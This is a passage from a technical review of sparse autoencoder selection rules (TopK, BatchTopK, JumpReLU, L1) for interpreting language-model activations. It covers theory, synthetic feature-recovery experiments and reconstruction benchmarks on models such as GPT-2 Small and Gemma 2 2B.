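| JumpReLU with L0 | Varies, with no set mean | Every set of a given size equally likely | Uniform over a range |

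None of these priors allows for latents that tend to occur together. Under all four, the codes of different tokens are also independent draws from one distribution, so the tenth token of a text should need about as many latents as the five-hundredth, and one token's code should not help predict the next. For BatchTopK, independence is an approximation because the derivation treats the whole dataset as one batch. In a finite batch, a token that uses more latents leaves fewer for the rest.

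Language activations don't behave this way. *Priors in Time* measured the activations of two language models on text from the Pile, a large public collection. The activations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, rose steadily with position in the text, but it stayed nearly constant in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position. The correlation between a token's activation and earlier ones also changed with position. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens, though 500 vectors would account for some of that by chance.

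An SAE's codes need not follow its prior. If neighbouring activations are similar, a TopK SAE will often give them similar codes. BatchTopK can also give later tokens more latents, which TopK can't. But the flexible budget seems to do little to capture the dependence between tokens. The paper split Gemma 2 2B's activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and compared each with the SAE codes, using a similarity score called CKA. TopK and BatchTopK had identical scores, 0.35 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. An alternative method predicts each activation from its context, then uses a sparse code for the remainder. Its predicted component scored 0.75 on the slow part. The method's reconstruction error on web text was 0.139, the same as BatchTopK's, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the difference.

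### The shapes that a rule can pick out

Hindupur and colleagues study which inputs can activate a latent. For ReLU and JumpReLU, these inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary, where the pre-activation exceeds a fixed value. A latent can therefore match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. Under TopK without offsets, multiplying an input by a positive number does not change how the latents rank. The inputs that activate each latent therefore form a set of cones starting at the origin, so TopK can separate concepts by angle but not by length. TopK also gives every concept the same number of latents. They did not study BatchTopK, but with a global threshold its latents have flat boundaries like JumpReLU's, and the number of latents per concept can vary.

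They tested the separation claim on six clusters of points in a plane, 60° apart, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle that the outer ones form, so no straight line can cut off an inner cluster without also cutting off an outer one. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every point of a cluster and on no other point. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK's scores were similar for the two and fairly low. The clusters are well separated by angle, and TopK can form regions that separate them this way, but it evidently did not learn those regions.

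The result on dimension was clearer. Five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions, with the same total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of directions. With k = 8, it reached 80% only on the 6-direction cluster, and a k large enough for the 126-direction cluster gave the 6-direction one far more latents than it needed. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents to each cluster and explained more than 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

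Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove a related bound in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They consider a fixed direction, such as the one for the word "wait", together with random variation spread evenly over D perpendicular directions. Keeping the K entries with the largest absolute values captures, on average, at most a fraction (K/D)(2 ln(2D) + 2) of the random variation. For K = 32 and D = 1,000, the bound is 55%, and direct calculation gives about 20%. The fixed direction is kept whenever it is strong enough to rank among the top K. A latent that seems to respond to reasoning may therefore be responding to a word that often accompanies it.

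In these cluster experiments each point belongs to exactly one concept, whereas under the superposition hypothesis an activation is the sum of several features. Some concepts also have a geometric shape. For example, language models appear to place the days of the week around a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that an SAE can capture a curved concept only through a group of latents whose directions together span it. No single latent therefore represents the concept. A circle centred on the origin of a plane needs at least three directions if the codes must be non-negative, or two if they can also be negative.

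### From the derivation to a trained network

The projection result is exact for any pre-activations the encoder produces, including bad ones. If the weights are fixed and the decoder directions are perpendicular, have length one and match the encoder's, BatchTopK's pooled selection reconstructs a batch at least as well as TopK's. But this guarantee doesn't cover SAEs trained separately with each rule, because the two rules send gradients to different latents during training and so produce different weights.

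The derivations also don't show that training finds the best dictionary. Learning the encoder and decoder together is a non-convex problem, so gradient descent can settle on a poor solution. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different latents. Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a perfect dictionary, and they say that their model doesn't describe full SAE training. It is an empirical question whether language models' features have the angles, dimensions and independence that a selection rule assumes. The question is hard to answer on real activations because nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

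## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

In synthetic data, unlike in real activations, the true features are known. An experimenter chooses a set of feature directions and builds each artificial activation by picking at random which features are present, giving each a strength and adding up the scaled directions. The experimenter trains the SAE only on these sums, then can compare its dictionary with the original directions. The experimenter also knows the average number of features per sample, called the data's true L0, and so can set k to the right value or deliberately to a wrong one.

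The usual measure of recovery is the cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest decoder column, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Many experiments count a feature as recovered when this similarity exceeds a cut-off such as 0.8 or 0.9. The measure works best when the true features point in clearly different directions. Otherwise, as *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) notes, one learned direction can be similar to several true features at once.

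### Setting k slightly too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in their ICML paper *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained at another value learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction.

Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 learned all five directions. They then trained a second SAE with k = 1.8. BatchTopK allows a fractional k because k is an average over the batch. In a batch of 1,000 samples, it keeps 1,800 values. The second SAE started from the correct solution, so training must have caused any error in the final dictionary.

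Training moved the SAE away from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another's features. Reversing the correlation to −0.4 made the component negative. The latents did not mix features when the features were uncorrelated, and mixed them more as the correlation grew stronger in either direction or as k fell further below 2. When k was below 1.7, the latents resembled the true features so little that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not study the pattern systematically. With k = 1.9, letting the features overlap slightly made the results noisier but did not change the pattern.

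The negative components may matter most in practice, because most pairs of concepts in language seldom occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". Steering a model with that latent would also push the model's activation opposite to the Harry Potter direction, and that opposite direction may not correspond to any concept. They suspect that this helps explain why steering with SAE latents often gives disappointing results, but they did not test it.

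The larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with randomly generated correlations. The most frequent feature is present in about a third of samples and the rarest in 5%, and the true L0 is 11. With k = 11, a BatchTopK SAE learned the true features. With k = 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected. With k = 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

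A wrong k early in training can also cause errors that persist after k is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature data, moving k gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and holding it there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started at k = 20 ended with the correct features, while the one that started at k = 2 still had many incorrect latents. Makhzani and Frey lowered k during training to keep hidden units alive, and this result gives a second reason to start with a high k and lower it.

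### Why the error favours mixed latents

To find out why a trained SAE learns the wrong features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand with the true encoder and decoder directions. At k = 5, its mean squared error over 100,000 samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with its mixed latents. The trained SAEs reconstructed better than the correct one at L0 values below 11. SAE designs are usually compared by plotting error against L0, so a perfect dictionary would look worse than a mixed one whenever k is too low.

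A case with two latents, only one of which may be active at a time, shows where the advantage comes from. Two perpendicular features have strength 1. Only the first is present in 40% of samples, both are present in another 40%, and neither is present in the rest. With correct latents, the SAE reconstructs the first feature perfectly when it is alone but misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent is tilted towards the second feature, so that it points along (0.6, 0.4), the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when the first feature is alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 when both are present, and the average drops to 0.154. An SAE with one latent along the first feature and one along (1, 1) does better still, because it reconstructs every sample exactly. Its second latent represents a combination of features, like the "blue square" latent described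 earlier.

The first theorem in *Sparse but Wrong* states that in this two-feature setting, if the features ever occur together and only one latent may be active, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them.

The second theorem extends the argument to any number of features by making a small change to a correct dictionary. In some samples, latent i is active and feature j is present, but latent j was not selected. Tilting latent i by a small amount ε towards feature j restores part of what is missing in these samples, reducing the squared error by approximately 2εmᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. In samples where nothing is missing along feature j, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. With strengths of 1 and ε = 0.1, the error falls by 0.198 in a sample that lacked feature j and rises by at most 0.02 in any other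 sample. The ratio of improvement to harm grows as ε shrinks. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent will move away from it, as it did in the five-feature experiment.

The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. It assumes perpendicular features, shared encoder and decoder weights, and no offsets, and it predicts that a latent always tilts towards the missing feature, whatever the correlation. In the experiments, the mixing vanished without correlation and became negative when the correlation was negative. The centre b_dec probably explains the difference, because it can add the average amount of the missing features to every reconstruction. Tilting a latent towards or away from a missing feature then improves the reconstruction only if that feature is stronger or weaker than average when the latent is active, which depends on the correlation.

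### Estimating k from the decoder

In a language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be computed from the SAE alone. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Their measure, decoder pairwise cosine similarity, is

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of different latents i and j

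where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. A dictionary of perpendicular features has c_dec = 0. If two otherwise perpendicular latents of length one each contain a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, the cosine between them is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

On the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at k = 11. It was still lowest near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in 40 dimensions, which forced them to overlap. When they trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the original 50 features, c_dec was lowest near k = 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features present in a sample. Even at that k, the latents contained pieces of the features the dictionary had no room for. The best k therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the data.

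They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at a range of k on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each SAE, they compared c_dec with sparse probing scores on more than 100 classification tasks. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the toy data. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0. In both models, the curve bent at an L0 near 200, just above the L0 at which c_dec starts to climb, and sparse probing scores also peaked there.

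Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. They also surveyed SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts them, and found that most have an L0 below 100. The SAELens default is 100. If the correct L0 is about 200, many SAEs in use have far too few active latents.

At that layer, BatchTopK and JumpReLU both had a high c_dec and poor probing scores at low L0. c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At L0 values well above these, BatchTopK got much worse on both measures, while JumpReLU got only slightly worse on c_dec and kept much better probing scores. On the toy data, JumpReLU's L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients, whereas the researcher sets BatchTopK's L0 directly by choosing k.

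Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU does better because it has a separate threshold for each latent. Their evidence comes from the inner products between real activations and BatchTopK decoder directions. If a latent contains pieces of many features, these products should spread widely around zero. The spread was wide at L0 = 10 and at 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750, most products were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group had large values. They read this as a mixture, with 750 too high for some latents and still too low for others, so that no single k would be correct for the whole dictionary.

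Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values of k that are clearly too low. A flat curve like Gemma's doesn't identify a best value, and the agreement with sparse probing weakens at high L0. The method also requires a sweep over k, which TopK and BatchTopK were meant to avoid. A procedure that adjusts k during training to minimise c_dec worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The experiments cover only a few layers and leave out TopK, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected their BatchTopK results to apply to it because the two rules are so similar.

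### TopK and BatchTopK at the true L0

The second theorem gives a reason to expect BatchTopK to recover features better than TopK. It applies to TopK whenever some samples contain more than k features. If the number of features varies between samples, many samples exceed the average, so training favors mixing features even in a TopK SAE with k equal to the true L0. BatchTopK can give extra latents to the samples with more features.

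Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a direct comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated data from 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was equally likely to be present, with an average of 20 per sample. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent exceeded 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered only three, although it explained about two-thirds of the variance. JumpReLU also recovered almost none.

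In a second dataset, the features' frequencies ranged from about one sample in 300,000 to one in 16, closer to the uneven frequencies that researchers see in language models. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other SAEs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All of the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, so the difference in recovery did not show up in reconstruction quality.

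Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. Their data is also unusually crowded, with 20 random directions present in 100 dimensions, so the interference on a readout is typically √(20/100), or about 45% of a feature's own strength. A rough calculation suggests that an encoder with exactly the right directions would read about 40 absent features as strongly as a typical present one. BatchTopK may be more vulnerable to this noise because it ranks readings from different samples against one another, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The result is evidence against assuming that a finding about BatchTopK also holds for TopK, or the reverse.

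### A larger benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 present per sample. The features' frequencies fall off roughly as word frequencies do in text, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be present only when its parent, "dog", is. Features with the same parent never occur together, and there are weaker random correlations across the whole set. Interference is about 21% of a feature's strength by the same rough calculation, which is less than in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

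The SAEs had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because a real SAE probably also has fewer latents than the model has features. L0 ranged from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value. There were two measures of recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

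Among the three SAE types that use a TopK or BatchTopK budget, those with better reconstruction tended to have worse feature recovery. A matching pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It explained the most variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1. A Matryoshka SAE uses BatchTopK and also trains the first 128, the first 512 and the first 2,048 latents to reconstruct the input without the rest. It had the best recovery despite poor reconstruction. Ordinary BatchTopK fell between these two on reconstruction and recovery, with results very close to JumpReLU's. The benchmark does not include plain TopK, so it can't be used to check the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues.

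Matching pursuit's advantage in reconstruction came partly from exploiting interference. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and matching pursuit explained more of the variance even though its recovery scores fell, while the other types explained less of the variance. Stronger correlations between features had a similar effect on most of the SAEs, raising explained variance and slightly lowering F1, as expected if the SAEs were mixing correlated features.

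The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97, so the activations contained enough information for a higher score. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision, and no L0 gave nearly perfect scores on both. The designers suggest an L0 of 25 for most of the SAEs, which is below the true L0 of 34. This fits the earlier finding that a dictionary with too few latents needs a smaller k.

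At a low budget of L0 = 15, the number of dead latents also rose for BatchTopK SAEs and rose much more for Matryoshka SAEs, even though both had an auxiliary loss to revive them. Most of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. The dead latents seem to explain why Matryoshka's recovery scores fell at low L0. Computing a separate auxiliary loss for each group of latents reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

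### L1 and TopK on the same activations

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared TopK and L1-penalized SAEs on activations from a trained toy network instead of hand-built sums. The network compresses 32 features, each present in 5% of samples, into eight dimensions. In training, it kept the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, using three seeds per setting. Recovery here means the share of the 22 features that have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some decoder column.

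| SAE | Average L0 | Squared error | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

At similar L0, TopK always has the lower error, but it recovers clearly more features only when L0 is low. As L0 rises, both error and recovery fall within each method. An average sample contains 1.6 features, so every row has an L0 above the true value. The decline in recovery is consistent with the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when k was too high. But too high a k isn't always harmful, since TopK recovered every feature at k = 4, two and a half times the true L0.

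The table's figures for high k are less reliable than they appear. When Bal retrained two of the TopK SAEs with stricter control of numerical randomness, the one with k = 4 again recovered all 22 features, but the one with k = 13 recovered 18, compared with an average of about two in the table.

Bal also repeated Gao and colleagues' shrinkage test. At an L0 of about 4, the best activation values for the L1 SAE were on average 22.5% larger than those its encoder produced. For TopK, the average difference was −0.05%. Using the best values still reduced TopK's error by 65%, so its encoder was imprecise but not biased towards small activations.

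A latent's decoder direction can match a feature even when the latent fails to detect it. In the retrained SAE with k = 4, two of the 22 recovered features matched a decoder direction with a cosine above 0.999, but the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. Both features belonged to pairs that the toy network had stored as opposite directions, the arrangement h = f₁ − f₂ from the smallest case of superposition. The SAE had learned one latent for each pair, and because of the ReLU, that latent fired only for the feature on the positive side. AbsTopK keeps negative activations, so the latent would respond to both features, but it would then represent two unrelated features.

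For the original k = 13 SAE, Bal found that the closest latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features. The paper's abstract describes these 17 as having passed the 0.90 cut-off, but according to its detailed results only one had. In the retrained version, the closest latent never fired for three of the 18 recovered features.

### Whether a real model has a correct k

*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a forum post about toy-model results of this kind, makes the strongest claim for a correct k, which is that the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the data. The true L0 is well defined for the 50-feature data because the experimenter chose the features and decided whether each was present. In a language model, if a feature's strength can shrink gradually towards zero, the count depends on how weak a feature must be to count as absent. It also depends on whether a token about a golden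 retriever contains one feature or three, for the breed, the dog and the animal. *SynthSAEBench* counts every level of such a hierarchy, but a real model may not store the levels separately.

Even with an agreed list, a single average could hide a lot of variation. *Priors in Time* found that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises with position in a text, so an L0 that suits the tenth token may be too low for the five-hundredth. The histogram at L0 = 750 suggests that latents vary too, and the experiment with 25 latents showed that the best value changes with dictionary size. The figure of 200 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B is best understood as a good setting for dictionaries of 32,768 latents at the layers tested, rather than a count of the features in a typical token.

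Treating a low c_dec as a sign of a good dictionary also assumes that the true features are close to perpendicular, as they are by design in the toy data. If related concepts in a language model point in similar directions, a correct dictionary would have somewhat similar latents, and minimising c_dec could favour a worse one. The match with sparse probing is useful because probing doesn't depend on this assumption, but probing scores have other problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE evaluations, partly by checking them against the known features of *SynthSAEBench*. Two metrics failed badly enough that he advises against using them, and the others varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed.

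*SynthSAEBench* treats synthetic data as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a fixed direction is unlikely to do better on a language model, where some features may not be. Failures are therefore more informative than successes, unless the data is harder than real activations in some other way, as the crowded data of Korznikov and colleagues may be. The failure at low k is the best supported, because it appeared with and without overlapping features, has a mathematical explanation, and coincided with worse probing scores in two language models. It can occur without an exact true L0, as long as many tokens contain more features than k allows, which is a good reason to try values of k well above 32 or 64 before choosing one.

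## Reconstruction compared at equal sparsity

Researchers usually compare SAE designs on real activations by plotting each design's reconstruction error against L0 and looking for the lowest curve. Gao and colleagues argued for TopK this way in 2024, and Bussmann and colleagues did the same for BatchTopK later that year.

### TopK against the designs of early 2024

Gao and colleagues used residual stream activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and from a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4. In the GPT-4 series, they chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the network because they hoped it would have many features but not yet be specialised for predicting the next token. Every text was 64 tokens long.

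The baselines for TopK were the standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, the gated SAE, and an SAE with ProLU, an activation function that sets values below a learned threshold to zero, as JumpReLU does. All three have a penalty coefficient, so each needed a sweep. On GPT-2 Small, the ReLU sweep covered five coefficients and four learning rates, and the gated sweep covered five coefficients and three learning rates. The ProLU sweep covered six coefficients, three learning rates and two ways of approximating the gradient at the threshold. One of these approximations gave an L0 below 25 even at the smallest coefficients, so it could be compared only at high sparsity. The baselines had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer, so dead latents don't explain TopK's advantage.

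With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as the gated SAE. At L0 = 128, TopK's error fell faster than ReLU's as the dictionary grew.

TopK did better still on cross-entropy. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 Small, it disturbed the model's predictions less than any other design at the same L0. Even among SAEs with L0 = 128 and the same normalized MSE, the TopK ones degraded cross-entropy less, so the part of the activation they missed apparently had less effect on the model's predictions. The GPT-4 results showed the same pattern, though Gao and colleagues were less confident in those runs.

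These experiments showed TopK's advantage over L1-penalized ReLU SAEs more clearly than its advantage over gated SAEs, which depended on the measure used. They did not include JumpReLU SAEs trained with an L0 penalty, which appeared a month later.

### How much of the gap is shrinkage

An L1 penalty can harm reconstruction by making activations too small (shrinkage), by selecting the wrong latents or by producing a worse dictionary. Gao and colleagues isolate shrinkage with a test they call refinement, which re-optimises the activation values while keeping the selected latents and the decoder fixed.

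Refinement can correct activations that an L1 penalty has made too small, but it can't add a latent or change a decoder direction. For example, suppose x = (2, 1) and the two active latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 1.25 and 1.25 reproduce x exactly. With an L1 coefficient of 0.4, the lowest total loss is at 1.125 and 1.125, which gives the reconstruction (1.8, 0.9) and a squared error of 0.05. Refinement optimizes without the penalty, so it raises both activations to 1.25 and removes the error. If the encoder had selected only the first latent, the best reconstruction after refinement would be (2, 0).

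Refinement raised the activations of ReLU SAEs but not those of TopK SAEs, and it noticeably improved squared error and cross-entropy for both designs. TopK's encoder therefore also estimates activations imperfectly, though its estimates needed smaller corrections.

Refined ReLU SAEs still reconstructed worse than TopK SAEs. The remaining gap must come from what refinement holds fixed, the choice of latents and the dictionary. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by rescaling the latents of an L1-trained SAE. Refinement gives the SAE more room to improve, because it finds new latent values for every token, while rescaling fits only one scale and offset per latent.

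### Error as a function of dictionary size and k

TopK sets L0 exactly, so Gao and colleagues could measure how error depends on k and on dictionary size together. They fitted a formula to SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations. With n for the number of latents (m in the notation above) and natural logarithms, the predicted normalized MSE is

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

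The six constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

For n = 131,072 and k = 32, log n is 11.78 and log k is 3.47. The first exponent is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, so the first term is 0.220. The second exponent is −1.320 − 0.295 = −1.615, so the second term is 0.199. The two terms sum to a predicted error of 0.42, meaning the SAE would leave 42% of the variance unexplained. The table also covers a larger k and a dictionary 128 times as large.

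| Latents | k | First term | Second term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.42 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 32 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.30 |
| 16.8 million | 128 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.23 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence.

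The constant γ describes the interaction between k and dictionary size: extra latents reduce the first term more when each token can use more of them. Doubling the dictionary reduces that term by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128, whereas without γ the reduction would be about 1% at any k.

The second term doesn't depend on n, so it is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. At n = 131,072 it makes up about half of the predicted error. This "irreducible" term surprised Gao and colleagues, since a large enough dictionary could in principle reconstruct every activation perfectly. They included it because the fit was substantially worse without it. They guess that activations contain some components with little or no structure, which a dictionary learns extremely slowly. To test this, they trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions. Error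 fell as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 Small's activations, which also have 768 dimensions. Doubling the dictionary thus removes less than 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on real activations. Error that falls this slowly looks constant over the range of dictionary sizes that anyone can train.

The formula holds only when k is small compared with the dimension of the activations. As k approaches that dimension, the SAE can reconstruct well by learning the k directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every token, much like principal component analysis. On GPT-2 Small, signs of this appeared at k = 256. At k = 512, many latents fired on a large share of tokens, the trends in k changed, and dictionary size mattered much less. The formula's constants were also fitted to GPT-4 at one layer. In the series of related models, larger models needed larger dictionaries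 to reach the same error at k = 32, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

Gao and colleagues warn that lower error in a larger dictionary does not necessarily mean the latents are better. With the same k, a larger dictionary can transmit more information, because the choice of active latents also carries information. Specifying 32 latents out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits, and specifying 32 out of 131,072 takes about 426. A fair comparison between designs therefore needs equal dictionary sizes as well as equal L0.

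### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained every SAE on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with the same learning rate. They used dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small and one of 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B. The values of k were 16, 32 and 64.

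BatchTopK had lower normalized MSE and less cross-entropy degradation than TopK at every k on both models. It also did better across dictionary sizes on GPT-2 Small at k = 32, although only "largely" so according to one figure caption. The comparison across dictionary sizes excluded JumpReLU because its L0 could not be fixed at 32.

How BatchTopK compared with JumpReLU depended on the model. On GPT-2 Small, with 12,288 latents, BatchTopK had lower squared error and caused less cross-entropy degradation at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error at k = 16, 32 and 64, but it caused less cross-entropy degradation only at k = 16. JumpReLU caused less at 32 and 64.

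Squared error and cross-entropy can disagree because the language model doesn't use every part of an activation equally. The activation at the first position of a text is an extreme case. It is easy to reconstruct, but Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 Small, replacing it with its reconstruction raises the loss at that position more than elsewhere. Cross-entropy probably matters more than squared error for studying the model's computation through an SAE, and BatchTopK did not clearly beat JumpReLU on cross-entropy in the larger model.

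Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80, with a peak at the low end for the marker that begins each text. They took this as support for their view that a fixed k is too restrictive. The range shows that the number of active latents varies, but not that it follows the number of features in a token. Other ways of setting an input-dependent budget provide a better test of that.

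All three designs used the same learning rate, so the comparison involved less tuning than Gao and colleagues gave the methods they compared against. The JumpReLU SAEs also lacked the auxiliary loss for dead latents that the other two used.

### Whether the early ranking holds

In later comparisons, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently reconstruct worst, and in most of them BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK. Whether TopK or JumpReLU reconstructs better varies with the model, the dictionary size and L0.

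In the largest comparison, *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (which changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training) and ReLU. They advise anyone testing a new design to train SAEs across L0 values from 20 to 200, because many scores change with sparsity and noise at a single L0 can look like an improvement.

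*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated the TopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs from that collection. The table gives some of the results. Its error column shows unnormalised squared error, multiplied by 100 for Pythia, so errors are comparable only within a row.

| Model and latents | L0, TopK / JumpReLU | Error, TopK / JumpReLU | Rise in cross-entropy, TopK / JumpReLU |
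|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 4,096 | 20 / 19 | 3.11 / 3.34 | 0.521 / 0.579 |
| Pythia-160M, 4,096 | 160 / 155 | 1.30 / 1.34 | 0.125 / 0.116 |
| Pythia-160M, 4,096 | 640 / 626 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.010 / 0.007 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 | 80 / 84 | 2.067 / 2.004 | 0.219 / 0.188 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 | 320 / 348 | 1.301 / 1.155 | 0.062 / 0.062 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 | 80 / 86 | 1.416 / 1.418 | 0.094 / 0.094 |

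On Pythia, TopK had the lower error up to an L0 of about 320. In the second row, JumpReLU has the higher error but damages the model's predictions less. Bussmann and colleagues found the same pattern for BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma. On Gemma, JumpReLU was ahead in most comparisons with 4,096 or 16,384 latents, but the two were nearly level with 65,536.

Some of JumpReLU's lead on Gemma comes from using more latents. In the fifth row, it uses 348 per token and TopK uses 320. Interpolating between TopK's errors at k = 320 and k = 640 suggests that TopK's error would be about 1.23 at k = 348, so the extra latents explain roughly half of the difference in that row.

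Dead latents distort the Pythia results in the opposite direction. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 20, TopK's error was 2.35 and JumpReLU's was 2.69. But only 22% of the JumpReLU latents (about 14,400) fired during the evaluation, compared with 90% of the TopK latents. A TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, about 16,200 of them live, had an error of 2.63. Most of TopK's advantage therefore disappears when the two designs have similar numbers of live latents, so the comparison reflects how well each design keeps latents alive as much as it reflects the selection rule.

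ReLU's disadvantage is much larger than any of these differences. With 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 80, TopK's error was 37% lower than ReLU's on Pythia and 19% lower on Gemma. In its 2026 review of earlier designs, *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* also treats it as an established empirical result that TopK-type SAEs outperform ReLU-based ones.

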